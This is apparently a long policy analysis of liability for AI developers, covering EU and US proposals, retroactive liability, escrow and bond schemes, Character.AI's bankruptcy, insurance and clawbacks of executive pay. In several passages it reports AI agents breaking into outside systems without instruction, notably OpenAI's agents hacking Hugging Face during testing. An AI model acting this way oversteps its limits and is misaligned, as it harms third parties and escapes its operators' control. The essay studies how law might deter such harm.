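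The directive also has wider gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data, so neither Hugging Face after a hack nor a person unfairly rejected by a hiring system could use it. A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence doesn't depend on what the company's managers believed, so a developer that ran too few tests can't rely on its own ignorance.

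The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people bring negligence claims over AI, including for some harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. People whose harms the product rules don't cover therefore still depend on national law.

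### The American proposals

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October 2026, a new White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

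Existing law may not provide what Bessent describes. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a system that no human told it to attack. Law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that an agent might do something the law would punish a person for, and that current rules might hold nobody responsible. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports liability but objects to treating it as a reason to have no regulation. A regulator can require tests before release, whereas courts act after someone has been hurt.

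Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the hacking statute through their AI Agent Accountability Act. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes the bill's terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it as a plan the next day.

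Hawley presented the bill as a penalty for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But a test of "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" is closer to ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness. Even so, a developer that took the precautions common in its industry would probably owe nothing.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. This matters because the victims of a rogue agent have usually never dealt with its developer. Paul Ohm, a law professor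 who testified to Hawley's subcommittee, also recommended strict liability, but only for death or serious physical injury from AI-related cyber incidents.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model law that legislators could adopt. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out its main terms:

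- It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm.
- Developers are strictly liable if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or within 12 months.
- Victims have six years to sue from discovering the injury, and do not have to prove a defect.
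- All frontier developers in the chain are jointly and severally liable, while businesses that merely use the model are exempt.
- Contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses are void.

The thresholds keep ordinary disputes out, but they also make a family's burden of proof depend on how many other people died. If a model killed 99 people, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, as they do now, but they would not have to if it killed 100. Because the total can build up over 12 months, early victims might have to wait to learn which rule applies to them.

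Other proposals borrow more from ordinary product law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. They could sue over negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business using someone else's AI could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. A separate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and the businesses that use their systems a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

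Some legislators would instead reduce developers' liability in return for safety measures. The first version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers a defence against injury and property claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Supporters argue that this defence gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny before release. But certifiers would compete for developers' business, and if one wrongly passed a dangerous model, people harmed by the model could lose their claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower federal bill in 2025 that would protect developers who disclose information about AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

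### Open models and small firms

Supporters of strict liability argue that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability also means that courts do not have to decide how much testing was enough, which even specialists disagree about. A developer that must pay for all the harm has a reason to look for precautions nobody else has thought of, while under negligence it only has to take reasonable ones. But like any penalty imposed after the harm, strict liability influences only managers who see some danger.

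Kahn mentions three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for a customer's misuse has a reason to keep the model to itself and offer the finished service instead.

The objection about open models is more serious. A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, can't withdraw them or see how people use them, and others can strip out the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's model law would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from the model or its derivatives for five years after release. A company might respond by never publishing weights. Defenders of the rule would answer that release is the last chance to prevent the harm, so developers should have to take that harm into account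 when deciding whether to release.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. An American rule would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. 葉 reports that a British security firm got the Chinese model Kimi K3 to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If American companies stopped publishing weights, users could switch to models whose makers American courts can barely reach. Several Republican senators at Hawley's hearing argued more broadly that the US must not fall behind China.

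The institute's summary mentions no equivalent of the five-year limit for developers that keep control of a model. From the sixth year, the law would therefore, oddly, be more lenient on developers whose models nobody can recall.

A small firm's liability depends largely on whom the law covers. The institute's version exempts start-ups, universities and businesses that build on a frontier model, and stops large developers from shifting their losses onto them by contract. The AI LEAD Act defines AI much more broadly, to include software that uses algorithms to help make decisions, so many small companies could face claims under it. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its losses from a small software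 supplier.

### Three meanings of "retroactive"

People use "retroactive" for several kinds of late payment that American law treats very differently. Congress might pass a law in 2028 that makes a developer pay for a release in 2026. A court might apply the law in force in 2026 to harm that the release caused in 2034. Or the developer might have agreed before release to forfeit money if harm came to light later.

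Only the first meaning raises constitutional problems. Barbara Landgraf sued over sexual harassment at work, and Congress created a right to damages while her appeal was pending. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply the new right to her case. Courts presume that a law doesn't attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. A CLAIM Act that didn't address past conduct would therefore probably not cover models that had already caused harm.

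Congress can overcome that presumption with clear wording, and the Constitution then permits a good deal of retroactive liability. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease, including some miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The Court found this a rational way to spread the costs to those who had profited from the miners' work. But it said it would hesitate to approve such liability as a deterrent, because past conduct can't be deterred. The distinction matters for an AI clawback because its purpose would be to change a developer's decision to release a model.

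In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court found a limit to retroactive liability. A 1992 law required Eastern, which had stopped mining coal in the 1960s, to fund health care for its former miners, at an estimated cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five of the nine justices held this unconstitutional. Four of them considered it an unlawful taking of property because the burden was severe and reached far into the past, and Eastern could not have anticipated it. The fifth, Anthony Kennedy, held that it violated due process.

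The 1980 Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste, including waste they dumped before 1980, often without proof of carelessness. Lower courts have repeatedly upheld this, even after the Eastern decision. A similar law for AI could compensate people harmed by models already on the market. Developers would cite Eastern and argue that they had no warning they would have to pay, but their published warnings about catastrophic risk would weaken that argument.

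Criminal law is stricter because the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it occurred. The criminal penalties in the Hawley-Murphy bill therefore could not apply to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

The second meaning involves no retroactive law. If a developer carelessly releases a model in 2026 and it injures someone in 2034, the developer already owed a duty of care when it released the model. The main legal barriers to a claim are the time limits for suing and the loss of evidence.

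Clawbacks and bonds usually enforce terms set in advance. An employee whose contract lets the company reclaim a bonus for seven years knows this before earning it, and a developer that must post a bond as a condition of release knows the terms before release. When the company or regulator later enforces those terms, it doesn't change the legal consequences of a past act, so the limits on retroactive laws in *Landgraf* and *Eastern* hardly apply.

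That protection disappears if someone changes the terms afterwards. The Swiss government spent more than three years defending its order to cancel bonuses that Credit Suisse had already awarded, while the UK avoided that fight by exempting existing awards when it introduced clawback. For AI, a legislature could probably require a bond from a company that wants to keep offering an older model online, since that regulates what the company does next. It could not apply the same condition to published weights, because the company has already done what would need permission.

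## How an escrow or bond for AI companies would work

An escrow or bond makes an AI company more careful only if it puts more money at risk than the company already stood to lose. Moving cash from the company's own reserves into an escrow account usually doesn't do this, unless the cash would otherwise have been paid to the owners or spent on running costs before anyone could claim it. The history of Character.AI shows how soon cash can leave a company in these ways.

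### Where Character.AI's money went

In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's language models and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that about 30 of the company's roughly 130 staff moved with them. The deal cost Google around $2.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*. Investors received about $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the company's 2023 funding round, according to Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. At that price, the investors who put $150 million into that round would have received about $375 million.

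Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death followed in October 2024. It named the founders as well as Character.AI and Google, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The companies have not disclosed the sums in the settlements they agreed to in January 2026.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology, and that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the chatbot business for just over $32 million.

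Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would therefore raise about $45 million in cash, less than the company owed when it filed for bankruptcy. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, and 42 state attorneys general have objected to the terms for transferring users' chat histories.

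Injured users may see little of this money. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that Character.AI wants to sell its assets free of existing claims. Anyone with a claim would then have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. Secured lenders and the advisers running the bankruptcy collect first. The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the expected completion of the sales on about 31 December. Claimants who also have a case against Google can still seek payment from Google.

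*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI blamed its failure partly on legal costs but described its business as unsustainable even without them. In 2024 the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Investors took their profit before the claims arrived. Garcia had not yet sued, so there is no evidence that they sold to escape the lawsuits.

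### Whether creditors can still recover the 2024 payments

American bankruptcy law lets a trustee, or the bankrupt company itself, cancel "fraudulent transfers". These include payments meant to cheat creditors, but also honest payments for which the company got too little in return, if it was insolvent or the payment left it with too little capital. A company that buys back its own shares gets nothing its creditors can use, so a buyout of investors is an obvious candidate for cancellation.

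The federal rule covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, in this case since 12 October 2024. Google's deal dates from 2 August 2024, so the rule does not cover any payments made in the first ten weeks. But a trustee who sues within two years of the filing can also use state law, which usually reaches back four years, so those payments are not yet too old to challenge.

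A challenge would still be difficult. Reports differ on whose money the investors received. Techyes says Google paid them for their equity, but Olive says in *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal* that Character.AI bought them out with funds from the deal. If Google paid them directly, a court may decide that the money never belonged to Character.AI. The trustee would also have to show that the company was insolvent or short of capital in August 2024, just after it had sold a valuable licence.

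Another rule protects many payments made through a bank for shares, although courts disagree about how far it extends. Its only exception is for deliberate attempts to cheat creditors under the federal rule, with its two-year limit. If this protection covers the buyout, the longer state limit makes no difference. The company can also sell its right to sue, and Disney's bid includes "certain Company claims".

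Trustees do sometimes recover such payments. *In re Cyber Litigation Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, 2026) concerns NS8, a start-up that spent about $68 million in June 2020 buying back shares from early investors and employees. It filed for bankruptcy that October with $1.3 million in cash. The chief executive had invented most of its revenue, and the court treated his intent to defraud as the company's own, although most of the board did not know about the fraud. The trustee has since won rulings against several people who sold shares. The ruling against the chief executive came in August 2026, almost six years after the bankruptcy filing, and is not yet final. By then, professional fees in the bankruptcy had reached $11 million. Nobody has shown any fraud at Character.AI, so its creditors would have a weaker case.

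An escrow avoids this kind of pursuit because the money never reaches the investors. Buyers of private companies commonly put around a tenth of the price in escrow for a year or more, in case the seller's statements about the business prove false. A tenth of the $375 million in the example above would have been $37.5 million, nearly as much as the cash from the whole auction.

### The judgment-proof problem

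Even if the owners take no money out, a company may have too little to pay for the harm it could cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains that such a company has the same incentive to be careful as if the harm were no larger than its assets.

Suppose an AI company could release a model now, with a 3% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. If it spent a few more months on safety work, the chance would fall to 1%, but the delay would cost it $150 million. Waiting reduces the expected harm by $200 million (2% of $10 billion), so society as a whole gains $50 million. Under strict liability, the company compares the cost of the delay with a different figure:

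company's saving from delay = fall in the chance of an accident × what the company can lose

A company with $2 billion to lose saves only $40 million by waiting, so it releases the model now. It waits only if it has at least $7.5 billion at stake ($150 million ÷ 2%). This assumes the managers know the true risks. If they believe the delay would cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.1%, the company would need at least $75 billion at stake to wait.

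Shavell also showed that the problem is smaller under negligence. A court that knew these figures would find it careless not to wait, and a company that did wait would owe nothing after an accident. Waiting would remove the company's entire 3% risk of paying damages, so having $5 billion at stake would be enough to make it wait. A company with $2 billion would still release the model without waiting, because waiting would save it only $60 million in expected damages.

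Whether the largest developers have this problem depends on the size of the bill. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay $20 billion with about a fifth of its 2024 profit. It is less certain that OpenAI or Anthropic could pay that much. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over copyright. Investors value both companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, so either could probably raise $20 billion after an accident that left its business intact. But a valuation reflects expected profits, and it can collapse if customers leave or a government withdraws the company's main model. PYMNTS reports that the 2024 buyout valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion, about 50 times what its assets fetched at auction.

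A valuable company could also lose more from an accident than the damages it pays. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces reinforce liability mainly when the victims are the company's own customers. They do much less when an accident harms strangers, because customers may keep buying. Putting more money at stake would also not remove the causes of carelessness Trout identifies that are unrelated to a company's ability to pay, including the race for market share and overoptimistic founders.

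### Whose money goes into the fund

If the company with $2 billion moves all of it into an escrow account, it still has $2 billion to lose. Delaying the release still saves it $40 million, and it still releases the model. The escrow does keep the money available for victims. Without the escrow, if the owners took out $1.5 billion before the accident, the company would have only $500 million at stake, and delay would save it only $10 million.

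To make waiting worthwhile, someone else has to put up at least another $5.5 billion. New investors could do so, but they would have to control the company, or at least be able to press its managers to wait. A parent company could instead guarantee the debt, so that it too would gain from the delay. The guarantee would also stop the parent from shielding its wealth by putting risky work in a subsidiary.

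A surety could provide the money as a bond, but after an accident it would struggle to recover the payment from a company that had lost everything. Its influence on the company therefore depends on the price it charges in advance. Suppose an accident would cost the company $2 billion of its own money and the surety the other $8 billion. Leaving aside costs and profit, the surety would charge $240 million if the company released the model now and $80 million if it waited. By waiting, the company would save $160 million on the bond and $40 million on its own expected losses, for a total of $200 million, which equals the saving to society. But if the surety could not tell a careful release from a careless one, it would charge the same either way, and the company would save only $40 million by waiting.

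Depositing $7.5 billion in cash is expensive. At the earlier rates of 8% a year for capital and 4% earned on the deposit, it costs $300 million a year. The better decision on this one model is worth $50 million to society, so the deposit would have to improve six such decisions a year to cover its cost. The 4-point gap probably overstates the cost to society, because investors should accept a lower return on money that sits in safe bonds and is unlikely to be forfeited. But a young company that cannot raise more money has to cut research or safety work to pay the deposit.

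A surety ties up less capital because the same reserves can back many bonds that are unlikely to fail together. If the surety adds 30% to its $80 million premium for costs and profit, the bond costs society about $24 million, which is less than the delay is worth. But this advantage shrinks if many AI developers use similar methods and share a hidden flaw, since several bonds could then fail at once.

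### Terms of the scheme

American bills on AI liability mostly address who owes damages, not whether the liable party can pay them. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or their own funds. A rule for developers of the most capable general-purpose models could allow the same three methods but require a much larger sum.

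The duty to fund the escrow or post the bond would fall on the company that trains the model, with a guarantee from its parent company if it has one. The duty should begin before release, because a developer can harm outsiders while it is still testing the model, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A natural starting point is the day the developer first gives a model the means to act on outside computers.

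Regulators could set the amount as in the calculation above, by dividing the cost of the precaution by the reduction in risk it brings. They will know neither figure well, so they would probably set a few levels according to what a model can do and how widely people use it. The developer should not choose the amount itself, since it gains by understating the risk. For the riskiest level, the law might require $500 million in cash and a guarantee for the next $9.5 billion. The cash would cost about $20 million a year on the assumptions above. One fund could cover all of a developer's models. The law should raise the amount with inflation, which the US government failed to do for bonds on oil wells on federal land.

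An independent trustee would keep the escrowed money in government bonds, under terms that prevent the developer's other creditors from claiming it. Shares in the developer would not work as collateral, because they would lose their value in the same accident that created the claims.

**What triggers payment.** The fund would pay when a court orders compensation or the developer agrees to a settlement. A bond only guarantees what the developer owes, so if victims cannot prove their claims under the liability rules, the money goes back to the developer. Legislators could add simpler triggers for losses that are easy to verify. For example, the fund could cover a business's repair costs once investigators confirm that the developer's AI agent broke into the business's systems, whether or not anyone was careless. This would pay victims faster than a test of fault, but it would give the developer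 less credit for taking precautions.

An independent administrator could decide ordinary claims, with an appeal to the courts. Neither the developer's board nor an agency that approved the release should decide them, because each would be judging its own mistake. BP's escrow after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill worked roughly like this. An outside lawyer ran the claims process, and BP agreed to pay in $20 billion over several years and pledged other assets in the meantime. But BP set up the fund after the spill and under heavy political pressure, so it is a model for paying claims, not for deterrence.

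After a payment, the developer would have to refill the fund within a few months or stop offering the model. This requirement may matter more than the cash, as the need to renew a bond probably did for Texas oil producers.

**Mergers and buyouts.** The rule should cover any transaction that pays out owners or transfers most of the key staff or technology. If it applied only when a company changed hands, it would have missed the Google deal, in which Google took a licence and hired people but did not acquire the company. In any covered transaction, the buyer would have to take over the guarantee, or the sellers would leave part of their proceeds in escrow.

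A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it would have to provide the whole guarantee on the day of publication. A surety would charge little for a weak model, but it might refuse to cover a dangerous one, because it could not monitor what other people did with the weights.

### How long to hold the money

The holding period should depend on how long it takes to discover harm. OpenAI took nearly a week to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic corrected an omission from its February 2026 risk report later that year. If such delays were typical, a year or two would be enough.

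The incidents disclosed in 2026 are probably not typical of how quickly failures are discovered. A break-in leaves traces and has a victim with good reason to investigate, and Anthropic could find its omission in its own records. But if a coding agent put the same subtle weakness into thousands of programs in 2027, criminals might not discover it until 2031. A list of incidents disclosed in 2026 cannot include failures from that year that nobody has noticed yet. In banking, where regulators have more experience, fewer than half of the bad outcomes surfaced within three years, and about 70% within four.

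For a model that the developer runs on its own computers, the holding period should start when the developer withdraws the model. If it started at release, a model still in use after five years could cause new harm with no money set aside to pay for it. Published weights have no withdrawal date, so the law would have to set a fixed term from publication, perhaps ten years.

The trustee could return the money gradually. If failures surfaced as slowly as they do in banking, a fund kept in proportion to the failures not yet discovered would still hold more than half its original amount after three years and 30% after four. Equal yearly payments over four years would leave a quarter after three years and nothing after four. Early repayment barely weakens the incentive to be careful if few accidents are still to come. But it matters a great deal to anyone hurt late, because less money would be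 left to compensate them, and a single accident in the fifth year may cost as much as one in the first.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can replace the surety's guarantee, and a law could require it. The insurer can inspect the developer's work, charge more for risky practices, make the developer pay the first part of any loss, or refuse cover. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the loss of the developer's incentive to be careful.

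Trout discusses critics of this approach, who point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. In response, Trout proposes an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. With no rivals, that insurer would have no reason to lower its standards to attract clients. The law would also bar a developer from buying cover from an insurer it owns alone, since no outside money would be at stake. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea but did not pay for the research.

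Insurers do not yet offer cover close to the sums in the example. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. That $300 million is 4% of the $7.5 billion needed. American nuclear insurers, with decades of experience, cover $500 million for each power station site. Requiring $10 billion of private cover would now effectively ban any developer without a wealthy parent company or reserves of its own.

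### Making other developers share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other leading developers would cover the rest. The proposal is based on the state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers with contributions from the surviving insurers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

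In the running example, the company still loses only its own $2 billion, so delay saves it $40 million. But the other developers would owe the remaining $8 billion, so the company's delay would save them an expected $160 million. The company needs another $110 million to make waiting worthwhile, which the others could afford to pay. They could also press it to wait by refusing to share safety tools. Friedman expects developers to watch one another closely for this reason and to agree on common safety practices.

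Such a bargain may not happen. If there are five other developers, each has about $32 million at stake and may hope that the other four will pay. Developers that agree to delay each other's products could also be running a cartel, although Friedman suggests exempting genuine safety agreements from competition law. Another weakness is that the proposed formula measures a developer's size, through computing power, model size and revenue, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before.

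Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every American operator contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. The limit is more than $150 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in total. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators have also run a joint institute that inspects their plants, but they had reasons besides shared liability to set it up, including fear of stricter regulation and of what another accident would do to the whole industry.

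In Friedman's main version, the other developers pay only once the responsible developer has run out of money, so that the responsible developer cannot pass on costs it could have paid itself. But Friedman sees a case for rescuing a developer whose collapse would set back safety work or hand its technology to someone less careful. Friedman suggests treating the other developers' payments as a loan, because a developer that expected a rescue would have less to fear from an accident.

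### Extra damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages when a model causes an accident that could easily have been much worse. These damages would reflect the larger risk the developer took, so the developer would pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money.

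Suppose the same flaw in the model also creates a 20% chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm, and that only one of the two accidents can happen. The larger accident would leave $8 billion of harm unpaid, which at a 3% chance averages $240 million. To recover that amount through the smaller accident, which has a 20% chance, the court would add $1.2 billion to the $50 million in damages. If delay cut both risks by two-thirds, it would now save the company about $207 million, so the company would wait.

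This approach needs no fund or insurer, but it works only if smaller accidents with the same cause would usually come before a catastrophe. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not occurred, and each side's experts would give very different figures. The extra damages in the example are 24 times the harm. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the harm will rarely be constitutional, so courts might strike down such an award. A company that could not pay $1.25 billion would also escape part of this penalty, so Weil's proposal works better with compulsory insurance.

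The table compares the schemes for the company with $2 billion, which will wait only if it saves at least $150 million.

| Scheme | What the company saves by waiting | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $40 million | – |
| Escrow of its own $2 billion | $40 million | – |
| Bond or insurance for the other $8 billion, at one price for all | $40 million | – |
| Bond or insurance for the other $8 billion, priced by risk | $200 million | An outsider who can judge the risk and has the capital |
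| Shared industry liability | $40 million, plus up to $160 million from other developers | Developers reaching an agreement |
| Extra damages for near misses | About $207 million | Smaller accidents with the same cause |

### Harms larger than any fund

A fund can change a decision even if it is smaller than the largest possible harm. In the example, $7.5 billion is enough to prevent an accident that would cost $10 billion. For rarer and larger disasters, however, the necessary fund soon becomes impossibly large. Suppose the accident would cost $1 trillion and the delay would cut its chance from 0.03% to 0.01%. The delay is still worth $200 million to society, but the company would choose to wait only if it had $750 billion at stake. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the US $16 trillion, which is more than the whole industry could pay. To prevent harm on that scale,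 a regulator would have to require the safety work directly or forbid the release.

### Small developers

A large bond would also keep some companies out of the market. Shavell pointed out in later work that requiring a minimum level of assets can exclude careful companies whose activities would benefit society. A risk-based premium is fairer to them than a cash deposit, since a small company with a harmless model would pay almost nothing. But a start-up whose model could do $10 billion of harm should not be exempt just because it is small. It has less to lose than a large company, so liability alone gives it less reason to be careful. Legislators could reduce the burden by letting a university or start-up release such a model through a larger company that provides the guarantee, though this would strengthen the companies that already dominate the industry.

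### Hidden incidents

A company that can lose money after an incident has a reason to hide it. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $300 million from the fund, and that outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an unreported incident. If the penalty is the same either way, hiding the incident costs only $90 million on average. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $1 billion to make reporting less expensive than hiding. If the law halved the charge for prompt reporting to $150 million, any concealment penalty above $500 million would be enough.

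The scheme could encourage developers to report incidents by charging them only for harm that victims could show, and not for the report itself. Regulators could also offer employees who report concealment a share of any penalty, as the SEC does for people who report securities fraud. Neither measure helps when the developer has not noticed the incident, so the scheme would also have to require developers to keep records of what their AI agents do.

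### Release from abroad

A developer could avoid a bond requirement by moving to a country without one. A US law can prevent some of this by covering any company that sells access to a model in the US, wherever the model was trained. A bond is then more useful against foreign companies than domestic ones, because an American court may be unable to collect damages from a developer in China but can order an American surety to pay. Cloud companies could also refuse to host a model without a valid bond. The requirement would not cover a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free and sells nothing in the US. American companies could build products on such a model, and legislators would have to decide whether those companies should provide the bond themselves.

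## Deferred pay and clawbacks for decision-makers at AI companies

A bond puts a company's money at risk, but the people who approved a harmful release may lose nothing. Leading AI companies pay their senior staff mostly in shares, and many employees have sold theirs before anyone could know the long-run effects of what they released. A rule like the UK's would keep some of that money recoverable for longer. It would probably influence hired executives and researchers more than founders, whose existing shares are often worth far more than a year's pay.

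### How the companies pay

Anthropic paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, almost $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options and including a salary of $654,167, according to Dina (2026) in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*. In 2026 the board also promised him and his sister Daniela, the company's president, restricted stock units, which are shares they will receive later if they meet certain conditions. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* reports that some of these units depend on the two staying at the company and some on its stock market listing, but neither condition concerns how Anthropic's models behave after release.

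Pay at other companies varies widely. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, paid Elon Musk $54,080 in 2025, but has promised him shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Alphabet reported pay of $10.9 million for Sundar Pichai. His pay was $213.9 million by a measure that includes changes in the value of his unvested shares, which malus could cancel.

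At OpenAI, by contrast, Sam Altman had no shares and a salary of $76,000, according to Fortune (February 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in court that he owned shares worth about $30 billion. Cancelling a year's pay would cost Altman very little and make almost no difference to Brockman.

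Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though Dina notes that the pledge is not legally binding. If the company cancelled some of a founder's shares, a founder who kept the pledge would personally lose only a fifth of them, and charities would lose the rest.

Other staff also receive large amounts of equity. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people. The company used to grant "profit participation units", which gave staff a share of its profits, but switched to ordinary shares after its 2025 restructuring. Anthropic offered staff software engineers salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any shares, according to an August 2026 article in Fortune.

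Start-up shares normally vest over four years, with none vesting in the first twelve months. OpenAI shortened that first wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025) explains in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the company wanted to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any shares.

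Ordinary vesting is a poor substitute for deferral, although both make employees wait. Vesting runs from the date of the grant and rewards people for staying. Someone granted shares in January 2023 on a four-year schedule would own all of them by January 2027, and could then approve a dangerous release without risking the cancellation of any of them.

### Selling shares before the results are known

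Staff at private companies cannot sell shares on a stock exchange, so the companies organise sales for them. The table's sources are 凤凰网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026) for three of OpenAI's sales, Fortune (2025) for a separate purchase by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* for Anthropic's plan.

| Sale | Amount | Company valuation | Buyer |
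|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.5 billion | – | – |
| OpenAI, by August 2025 | $1 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| Anthropic, early 2026 (planned) | $5–6 billion | About $350 billion | Outside investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself |

More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, for an average of up to $11 million each, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. Anthropic opened its sale to current and former staff who had worked there for at least a year. A minimum holding period only delays the sale of shares the employee already owns, whereas a UK bank can cancel a deferred bonus before it vests.

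OpenAI spent $7 billion of its own money on the August 2026 purchase, so future victims can no longer claim that money from the company. Cash also left Character.AI before its bankruptcy. When outside investors buy the shares instead, staff still turn their pay into cash, but the company's assets stay the same.

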